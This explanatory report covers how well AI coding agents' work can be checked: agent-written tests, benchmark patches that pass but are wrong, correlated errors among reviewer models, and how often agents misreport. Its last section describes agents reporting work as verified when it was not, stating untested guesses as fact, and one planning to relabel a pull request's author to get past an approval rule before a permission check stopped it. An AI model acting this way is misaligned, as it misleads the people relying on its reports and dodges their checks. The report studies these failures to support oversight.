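Agents often write tests just to see what a program does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. For all five models that wrote enough tests to compare, the test files had more print statements than *assertions*, which fail if a value breaks a stated condition. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions. A printed value exposes an error only if the agent recognizes it as wrong, which it may not do if the value looks plausible.

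Asking for more tests changed little. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files and solved 359 of the 500 tasks. When told to write at least one test file per task, it solved the same number, although 27 tasks went from failure to success and 27 from success to failure. Two other models were told not to write new tests. They solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks, which could be due to chance, and used 49% and 33% fewer input tokens. All the agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so these results apply only to the tests that agents add.

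Agents also test the wrong part of a program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either left out a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a helper function or stand-in instead. A helper function can pass its test while the live service keeps using the old code.

Changes meant to make software faster show a similar gap. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that only 11% of agents' performance fixes included a speed test or benchmark. When the researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover.

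Agents show some sign of progress in writing tests. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), better models wrote fewer, more precise tests that caught the right failures.

### Thinking of the input that fails

Even with a complete specification, a model still has to think of an input that breaks the code. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in twelve models, using 173 faulty programs that models had written for competitive programming problems. The problem statements define the correct output, and each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The twelve models had to supply an input and the output that a correct program would give. A test counted if the input was valid, a known good solution passed and the faulty program failed.

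| | Solved the problem | Exposed a fault it knew about | Spotted and exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 63.1% | 61.3% | 49.9% |

Skill at writing correct code was a poor predictor of skill at finding faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was much worse at spotting and exposing faults. The scores do not show how often a model would have flagged a correct program as faulty.

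The main difficulty was choosing an input that exposed the fault. On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, but only 63.8% made the faulty program give a wrong answer. When a model found such an input, it nearly always gave the right output too. The refund is the opposite case, because any input exposes the error but the right output is hard to determine. The oracle problem therefore played little part in these results, yet on average the models still missed more than a third of the faults they had been told about.

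A bad test can also make the repair worse. Models given a program identified as faulty fixed it in 47.6% of cases without a test, and in 41.6% when they wrote their own test first. When the tests were good, writing one made almost no difference (64.2% against 63.9%).

Agents' tests can help decide which patches to accept, but they also reject many correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the benchmarks had already graded. Tests from GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the right ones. Tests from Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.47% of the right ones.

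Suppose a team has 100 right patches and 100 wrong ones. About 50 right patches and at most 11 wrong ones would pass GPT's tests, so at least four in five of the accepted patches would be right. This is a much stricter filter than the 70% confidence cutoff in Kaddour's study, which let through 72% of the failing patches, although the patches were different. But GPT's tests would also reject about half of the right patches.

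Some of those rejections came from requirements that the agent had invented. For the web server Caddy, GPT wrote tests that required an error when a certain setting was empty. Nobody had asked for that error, and a correct patch failed because it didn't produce one.

### Patches that pass and are wrong

Tests written by people don't repeat the agent's misreading, but they cover only what the writers thought to check. The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the developer's original change and were meant to check it, so a different solution can pass them and still be wrong.

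In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed these tests, then added tests that rejected them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task for the web framework Django, the agent had to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number.

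Other estimates for the same benchmark are lower. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests instead of only those in the files that the original change had modified, and found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected errors in reading the test results, which overturned 169 passes and changed about a quarter of the leaderboard positions. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejected 7.6% of passing patches by GPT-5.6-sol.

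Yao and colleagues had an agent compare each passing patch with the task description and write tests for requirements that the patch might violate. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and another agent then confirmed that the description required the behaviour. A team building a new feature has no reference solution, so it cannot use this method.

On harder benchmarks, many more of the passing patches were wrong: 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tests specifically to avoid this weakness. Overall, 34.4% of 4,487 passing patches were wrong, but nearly two-thirds of those 4,487 came from DeepSWE. In one DeepSWE task, a test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. An agent's code made the file smaller by cutting off its end, which corrupted it.

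The way researchers strengthen tests affects how many patches the tests reject. When Yao and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. They point out that SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the reference patch, which includes choices the task left open, such as the wording of an error message. If only half of the rejections held up on SWE-bench Verified too, the 20% would fall to about 10%, close to the other estimates.

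Even a careful audit may leave out the refund error. Yao and colleagues picture three nested sets:

behaviour the tests check ⊆ behaviour the task requires ⊆ behaviour of the reference solution

A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong if the tests don't check everything the task requires. If the request never explains how to count the day of cancellation, a test that expects $21 may check something the task doesn't require. The audit could then attribute the error to the request and accept the patch. Published rates of wrong passes may therefore undercount errors from misread requests.

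Extra tests do not catch everything, either. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that tests added to a set of training tasks caught 264 of 484 patches that had wrongly passed. Many of the remaining tasks had no independent correct patch to check a new test against.

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because a program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested agents on 186 feature requests for which human programmers had once written vulnerable code. The agent with the most working solutions succeeded on 57% of the tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure on only 11.8%. Zhao reported that 79.3% of its working solutions were therefore insecure. The share of insecure solutions is probably lower for ordinary features, since people had already made security mistakes on these tasks.

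### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of people who run software projects. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each request or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

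METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. Some of the rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

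Fewer than half of the passing patches had a functional error, because the maintainers also rejected some that worked. They gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, and those errors are subtle because the tests had passed. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer may have good reason to refuse such a patch, but its users would get correct results.

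METR does not conclude that agents cannot produce mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked on old issues without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. METR advises treating a benchmark score as one piece of evidence about how useful an agent is.

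### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct work, though this seemed to be rare in METR's study. Maintainers looked at 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests.

SWE-bench Pro has more serious problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and labelled 200 as broken, while human engineers, five to a task, labelled 249. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and some task descriptions omitted behaviour that the tests checked. Other tasks had misleading descriptions, or tests that checked too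 little. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Experts audited every task for a revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which leaves out those with defective tests.

These faults also make Kaddour's results less certain, because that study used SWE-bench Pro to decide which patches were right. A reviewer that rated a correct patch highly would look overconfident if a faulty test had rejected it. Random grading mistakes would also push the measured AUROC towards 0.5. In the most extreme case, if tests wrongly rejected correct patches on 30% of the tasks, GPT's success rate would rise from 35% to 65%, compared with an average rating of 73%. The real correction is probably much smaller, since the agents must have failed some of the broken tasks anyway and some faulty tests let wrong patches pass.

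### Scenarios the agent cannot see

A team can write acceptance scenarios and hide them from the agent, as StrongDM does. If the software passes, it works in those cases, and the agent cannot have written code just to satisfy them. People have to choose the cases and specify the correct results, and any behaviour without a scenario remains unchecked.

A scenario would catch the refund error if it specified that a customer who cancels on day 10 receives $21, but not if it said only that the customer receives "a refund". Whoever writes the scenario need not notice that "unused" is ambiguous. They could copy a real case that the billing manager worked out by hand, because the manager already applied the rule to calculate the amount.

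Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how much agents gain from an outside check of this kind in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects, with each request building on the code the agent had left behind. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through the chains with a fresh conversation for each request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agents did not see the results.

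The agents completed about 95% of individual requests, but only 51% of chains of requests ended with every hidden test passing. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an error, and later work built on the errors they missed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request had failed, and on 61.1% when three or more had.

In another version of the experiment, the agent received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their errors, or a quarter to a half when the message included the name of the failing test. When they received the message without the test's name after every failed request, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 points.

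A hidden check can therefore find many errors that the agent still cannot fix. Telling the agent which test failed helps, but the test is then no longer hidden, and the agent could write code just to pass it. The experiment probably also had fewer misread requests than ordinary work, because three models had checked every description against its tests.

### General rules and random inputs

In *property-based testing*, a person states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. This addresses the main weakness in VIBEPASS, because nobody has to think of the failing input. But the person has to find rules that are true and strict enough to exclude wrong code.

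Some rules need no expected result at all. A *metamorphic relation* compares two runs of the same program. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a review of research, reports that 19% of contributions on generating oracles with language models used such relations, while 58% used ordinary assertions. For the refund, one relation is that cancelling a day later should pay a dollar less. If f(d) is the refund on day d, then

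f(d + 1) = f(d) − 1

Every formula of the form f(d) = c − d satisfies this, whatever the value of c. The relation would catch a formula that paid $2 a day, but it cannot tell the agent's 30 from the company's 31. Other rules can:

| Rule | Agent's formula, 30 − d | Correct formula, 31 − d |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is between $0 and $30 | Holds | Holds |
| Cancelling a day later pays $1 less | Holds | Holds |
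| Cancelling on day 1 returns $30 | Fails, returns $29 | Holds |
| Cancelling on day 30 returns $0 | Holds | Fails, returns $1 |

A billing manager might well think of the rule about day 1. The rule about day 30 sounds just as reasonable but would reject the correct code, so someone who knows the company's policy has to choose between them.

If code follows a rule on n random test inputs, then with 95% confidence it breaks that rule on fewer than about 3/n of the inputs that the generator produces. After 3,000 passes, that limit is one in 1,000. The tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears for only one value in four billion, as well as any error that the rule does not cover.

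Fuzzing also relies on random inputs, but usually looks for crashes, freezes and corrupted memory. It needs less from people, who only have to connect the fuzzer to the program and investigate what it finds. The method suits software that reads files from unknown sources, where any crash is a bug. The refund function never crashes, so a fuzzer could miss its error no matter how long it ran.

A fuzzer can detect wrong answers if it can compare them with another program's, such as those of the old system in Osmani's example. If the company already had billing code that counted the days correctly, the first random input would expose the agent's error. But refunds were a new feature, so there was nothing to compare the agent's code with. This may be one reason why random testing worked so well at Luu's former employer, Centaur. Processors for personal computers have to run existing software,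 so their designers have a detailed standard for correct results.

### A valid proof of the wrong refund

A machine-checked proof covers the inputs that random tests miss, but it compares the code only with the written specification. Suppose the refund agent writes the specification itself and defines the refund as a dollar for each unused day. The plan's days are numbered 1 to 30. Because the agent counts the day of cancellation as used, it defines the unused days after a cancellation on day d as every day k for which

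d < k ≤ 30

The code returns 30 − d. The agent can prove that this is always the number of unused days:

1. If the customer cancels on day 30, no later day remains. There are no unused days, and the code returns 0.
2. Suppose the code is right for day d. Cancelling one day earlier adds exactly one unused day, which is day d itself. The code's result also rises by one, so the code is right for the earlier day too.
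3. Starting from day 30 and repeating step 2, the code is right for every day back to day 1.

Every step is valid, and a proof checker would accept the proof. The company's rule differs by one symbol:

d ≤ k ≤ 30

Under this definition, a customer who cancels on day 30 has one unused day. The code still returns 0, so the proof fails at step 1. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either definition.

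With the proof, a reviewer has to check only the definition, but "<" looks as natural as "≤" to anyone who doesn't know the policy.

A specification can also be correct but incomplete. The property proved for lean-zip, that decompression restores the original file, would hold even for a program that left every file unchanged. A full specification would also have to cover the size of the compressed file.

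Proofs also depend on assumptions about the world outside the code. The refund proof assumes that the program has the correct cancellation date. If the program gets the date from a server in another time zone, a customer who cancels late in the evening could lose a dollar even though the definition is right and the proof is valid.

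## Whether a second model catches what the first missed

Another reader might notice a misreading that tests and proofs repeat, and that reader is often a second model.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose 100 errors reach review, and each of two reviewers misses 30 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 30 errors that got past the first, which leaves 9. If both miss the same 30, the second reviewer catches none of the errors that got past the first.

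Most pairs fall somewhere in between. When each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, the share that gets past both is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they coincide. With m = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, between 19 and 20 of the 100 errors get past both. The second reviewer is as good as the first, but it removes only about a third of the errors that remain.

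Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are hard for anyone to find. Suppose nobody can detect 20 of the 100 errors from the code and the request, as with the refund. Each reviewer misses those 20 and 10 of the other 80. Even if the misses among the 80 are independent, about 21 errors get past both.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 6 of every 100 correct patches, and a patch needs approval from both, the pair wrongly rejects between 6 and 12 of them.

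### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

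In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models by ability and compared each one with similarly able models from other developers. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement two models would reach by chance, given their accuracy.

These results are a reason to be cautious about second opinions, but they do not give a value for φ in the formula. Kim's percentages measure how similar two models' answers are when both are wrong, whereas φ depends on how often both are wrong. A multiple-choice question also presents every model with the same tempting wrong option, and a code review does not.

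Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation directly for 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On mixed general questions, it averaged 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. If code reviewers' misses were equally correlated, choosing a second reviewer from a different developer would make little difference. In the example with 100 errors, about 20 would get past two reviewers from the same developer, compared with about 19 for two from different developers.

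Adding more models soon stops helping. Chen points out that a system that chooses among several models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. All 67 models failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On programming tasks, all the models in the pool failed the same 7.9%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a similar limit for panels. A common formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

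n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled passages of text, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Their nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

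In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using agents from several developers and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

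Most of the shared failures came from two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and let the majority decide each output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. A majority vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, but it keeps the circle mistake whenever two of the three programs share it.

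Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems to measure how much reliability is lost when programs don't fail independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The researchers read the code and found that programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same underlying fault.

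These two studies concern mistakes in writing code. A model that would have made the same mistake seems likely to accept it in review, but only tests of reviewers can show how often that happens.

### How many errors AI reviewers catch

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in code written by another model. Its training data included bugs that people had inserted on purpose. OpenAI reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also described bugs that did not exist.

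Tests on real defects have given less impressive results. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on the pull requests that introduced user-reported bugs into established projects. The best reviewers found about a third of the known defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%. A third is a poor result for a safeguard, but it does not show that the models are worse than people, because the benchmark contains only defects that anyone who reviewed the original changes had also missed.

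In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested newer models on errors similar to the subtle ones this report covers. They collected 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests or a close comparison with the official fix showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each patch in a new conversation, with the task description and the ability to run code. An effort setting controlled how much work they did before giving a verdict. The table shows the share of wrong patches they accepted.

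| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Cost of a high-effort review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 1 cent |

False alarms were much rarer. In most settings the reviewers rejected 2 to 4 of the 35 correct patches. Haiku at medium effort did worst, rejecting 7. A team can therefore rely more on a rejection than on an approval. If one patch in six is wrong, as among comparable Django patches, then 83% are correct before review, and 91% are correct among those that Opus accepts at medium effort.

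The table may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting them could be reasonable. A model made that judgement, and nobody has confirmed it. Of the 6 patches that clearly broke a stated requirement, Opus accepted only 1 at medium or high effort. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

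People and models also look for different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. Formatting accounted for 19% of the AI comments and about 3% of the human ones. About a quarter of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI ones.

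In the same study, three AI reviewers received changes that people had already reviewed, along with the full project. The AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. This comparison is harsh, because a second person would also fail to repeat much of what the first had said. Instruction files are also not code, and no test can decide whether one is right. But the refund patch is missing a rule, and the AI reviewers rarely mentioned that kind of error.

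### A different model

In Shen's data, two models reviewing the same patches mostly missed the same errors. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 26, Haiku at high effort accepted 28, and both accepted the same 21. They would have shared about 13 if their misses had been independent, and 26 if the overlap had been as large as possible. Requiring approval from both would lower the share of wrong patches accepted from 47% with Opus alone to 38%. The extra review costs about a cent, but it would raise the number of correct patches rejected from 2 to between 4 and 6.

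Asking Opus to review again at higher effort helped less than asking even a smaller model from the same company. Opus's medium-effort and high-effort reviews accepted the same 24 wrong patches, so the second review would have caught only 2 more. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews without changes, the verdict was the same every time.

A reviewer from another company may catch even more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) returned to the 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work and added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the work, found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%. Claude and GPT both missed 65 errors, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses had been independent.

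The gain may have come at least partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being made by a different company. The mixed pair found only slightly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone (82 against 76, out of 145), and the difference could be due to chance. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below a fresh review by Claude. Claude also had the best overall score on the ten pieces that were code. These figures are rough because Song used an automatic matching program to decide which errors a review had found and did not check its decisions by hand.

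The strength of the reviewer matters even more when the reviewer can change the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 competition problems and review each other's solutions. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. The table shows how many of the returned programs passed hidden tests.

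| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT's programs, it fixed 26 and broke 5. When GPT reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with one that failed. GPT's review of its own programs achieved about 70% of the gain from Claude's review, so most of the benefit for GPT came from having any review at all. No combination beat Claude working alone. A team with one clearly stronger model should probably let that model write the code, and should not let a weaker reviewer rewrite it.

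A common reason for choosing another company's model is to avoid *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own work too highly. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having two models rate their own and each other's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Some of this preference for GPT's patches may have been justified, because GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment.

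Both models were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of overconfidence. Neither model was better at telling right patches from wrong ones when the other had written them. Gemini's AUROC was 0.57 on its own patches and 0.55 on GPT's, while GPT's was 0.55 on its own and 0.39 on Gemini's. The sample of 25 is too small to show that GPT was worse than chance on Gemini's patches, but there is no sign that using a model from another company helped.

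Research by Goel and colleagues suggests that a second model may miss the first model's errors if it tends to make similar ones. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. Each judge scored models more favorably when their mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. A judge with no answer key has to rely on what it has learned, so it tends to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Whether two models come from the same company is only a rough guide to whether they make the same mistakes, so a team could test candidate reviewers on past patches with known errors and count the errors that each one catches and the team's current reviewer misses.

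### A different instruction or different information

Changing the instructions for a second review can matter as much as changing the model. Before any work began, three models in Kaddour's study predicted whether each task would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. When they later reviewed patches with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on 44%, and 38% of those agreements were right.

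Out of 100 tasks, unanimous wrong predictions fell from about 76 to 27, while unanimous right ones rose from about 11 to 17. The reviewers could also see the patch by then, so the instruction to hunt for bugs may not explain the whole change. A team can use the new disagreements to decide where to look. Agreement remained a poor reason to skip human review, since the models were still wrong in most of the cases where they agreed.

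Instructions also affect what a reviewer does with a defect it has noticed. In Shen's study, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, even though 111 of them described the defect. The prompt told reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional fault that mattered, and they apparently decided that the defect didn't matter. A second reviewer could instead list every case in which the patch might behave unexpectedly and leave the verdict to someone who knows what the software is for. Nobody in the study tried this, and it would produce more comments to read, but someone would then see observations like those 111.

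Neither change helps if the reviewer lacks the facts. A reviewer can get some of them by running the code, but at low effort Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews. At medium effort it ran more tests and caught 11 more wrong patches, though the study cannot show that the tests were the reason.

Other facts have to come from outside the project. Records of a few past refunds would settle what "unused" means in the refund request, but using another company's model or telling the model to be more suspicious would not.

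In the earlier example, about 21 of the 100 errors got past both reviewers, and 20 of those could not be detected from the code and the request. A second reviewer that caught all of the other 80 would still miss those 20. One that was no better at reading code, but had records that exposed half of the 20, would reduce the number missed to about 11.

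## How often agents misreport their work, and whether newer models do so less

A reviewer who lacks the facts has to rely on what the agent says it did, so it matters how often agents get that wrong. One of the few counts from ordinary work is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe how the model was tested. For this one, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of the model.

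### Blatant problems in 886 sessions

Anthropic had Claude screen the transcripts using two prompts. With the first, Claude looked for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable. With the second, it looked for mistakes that a competent employee would not make and that would surprise or concern colleagues. Anthropic then grouped similar problems.

| Problem | Cases | Per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
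| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5 |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3 |

More than nine in ten sessions had none of these problems, even if each of the 73 cases came from a different session. Sixty of the cases were guesses stated as fact, false claims of completion or invented details, which is about one for every 15 sessions.

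The true rate of false reports is probably higher. Anthropic was collecting evidence that the model could not yet replace its researchers, so it looked for striking mistakes and did not try to estimate an error rate. A model that reads a transcript can also recognize a false report only if the transcript contains evidence that it is false. In the refund example, the request, code, passing tests and confident summary would all be consistent with one another, so the screening would almost certainly have missed the false report.

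Agents also make smaller misstatements in sessions that go well. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's descriptions of several sessions of roughly median value, including two that produced useful work. In one of these, Claude said that "tonight's run" had verified a pull request, although the code had changed after that run. In the other, it told an engineer that a software kit lacked a program file that the kit did include.

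### Three false reports and who caught them

In the first of Anthropic's cases, an engineer had just switched on a change in a live service and asked Claude to monitor it. About six minutes later, Claude reported no sign of errors. It had searched the logs for one error name, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. An hour later, it still saw no reason to switch the change off.

Claude estimated that the incident had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests, but the real number was about a million. Requests that hung until the user gave up, or until they reached a one-hour limit, never wrote the log entry that Claude was counting. Claude then linked a third kind of error to the incident, and the engineer questioned this. The alert for that error had gone off three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change could not have caused it. Claude had repeated the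 claim from a *subagent*, a separate copy of Claude handling part of the work, without comparing the times. By Claude's count, this was the third time in the review that the engineer's doubts had exposed a real mistake.

In the first report, Claude mainly failed to check, since searching for other error names would have taken little effort. It also overstated what it had looked at. If Claude had reported no errors "of the one kind I searched for", the engineer could have seen that other kinds were unchecked. The low estimate is closer to ignorance, because Claude seems not to have realized that its log left out the worst-affected requests.

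In the second case, a user asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude edited the workflow that produces the report. Without running it, Claude confirmed that the steps connected properly, simulated the permission rules and looked for mismatched data types. It should then have run the workflow, but instead it told the user that it had verified the change "end-to-end" and that the run should go through. The user started the workflow straight away and got an error.

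Claude overstated its checking here, since its own log of checks included no end-to-end test. It may still have sincerely believed that the workflow would run. The user caught the problem within minutes because the program failed visibly. If the workflow had run and produced a wrong revenue figure, the false assurance could have gone unnoticed for months.

In the third case, Claude was helping a user look for bugs in a new vault for credentials, the keys that programs use to identify themselves. It suspected that two vaults connected to the same agent could hold keys with the same name, and it opened a test session to find out. It did nothing in that session, but it reported the problem as established and warned that one customer's requests could go out with another customer's credentials. When the user asked whether there was any proof, Claude looked at the session, found no events in it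 and admitted that "we never looked".

Anthropic classes this as fabrication. Claude described an untested theory in words that implied a test result. The quoted messages do not show whether Claude knew at the time that the session was empty, or whether the security flaw is real. An agent can invent its evidence and still be right, which makes this kind of misreport harder to notice.

In all three cases, Claude found its mistake once the software failed or someone questioned a claim. The empty session and the time of the alert were already in its records. This fits the view that agents can often find their errors but don't look for them. But the users also helped, because each question directed Claude to one doubtful statement in a long session. A user who didn't know which errors to expect would have had no reason to ask.

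*Mythos 5 Failure Log* goes further and suggests that in many of these mistakes, the model knowingly did something wrong. That fits some cases in which Claude worked around a block. In one, a pull request needed two approvals because an agent had written it, and Claude planned to relabel the author as a person so that one approval would be enough. An automatic permission check stopped it. The three cases above show no similar evidence of intent, and carelessness explains the reports equally well.

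### Failures that an agent can see

A small experiment posted on an online forum suggests that agents report failures they can easily see and miss the rest. One person had two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempt four tasks in a web browser, 20 times each. After every run, a program checked the page against a success condition the agent had never seen.

| Task | Mistral Small, false reports of success | gpt-oss-120b, false reports of success |
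|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Count elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Use changing controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete all but one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The agents falsely reported success in 91 of the 160 runs and never reported that they had failed. The experimenter then made the failure obvious by ending the login session partway through the task. In 18 of 20 runs, Mistral Small reported that the login page had come back.

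In 34 of 89 runs of the login task, an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, logged itself out without noticing. It entered the username and password, saw a "Logout" link and correctly took this as a sign of success. It then clicked the link, and when the page showed a "Login" link instead, it cited that as evidence that it had logged in. The rate of this error varied from 10% to 60% between sessions.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often coding agents misreport their work. One person designed, ran and checked the experiment, the models are much weaker than the leading ones, and the tasks involved web pages, not code. The provider has withdrawn the Llama model, so nobody can repeat that part in the same form. The contrast between visible and invisible failures is more useful than the rates, and it matches what happened in the revenue workflow, where Claude acknowledged the problem as soon as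 it received an error message.

### Four tests of diligence

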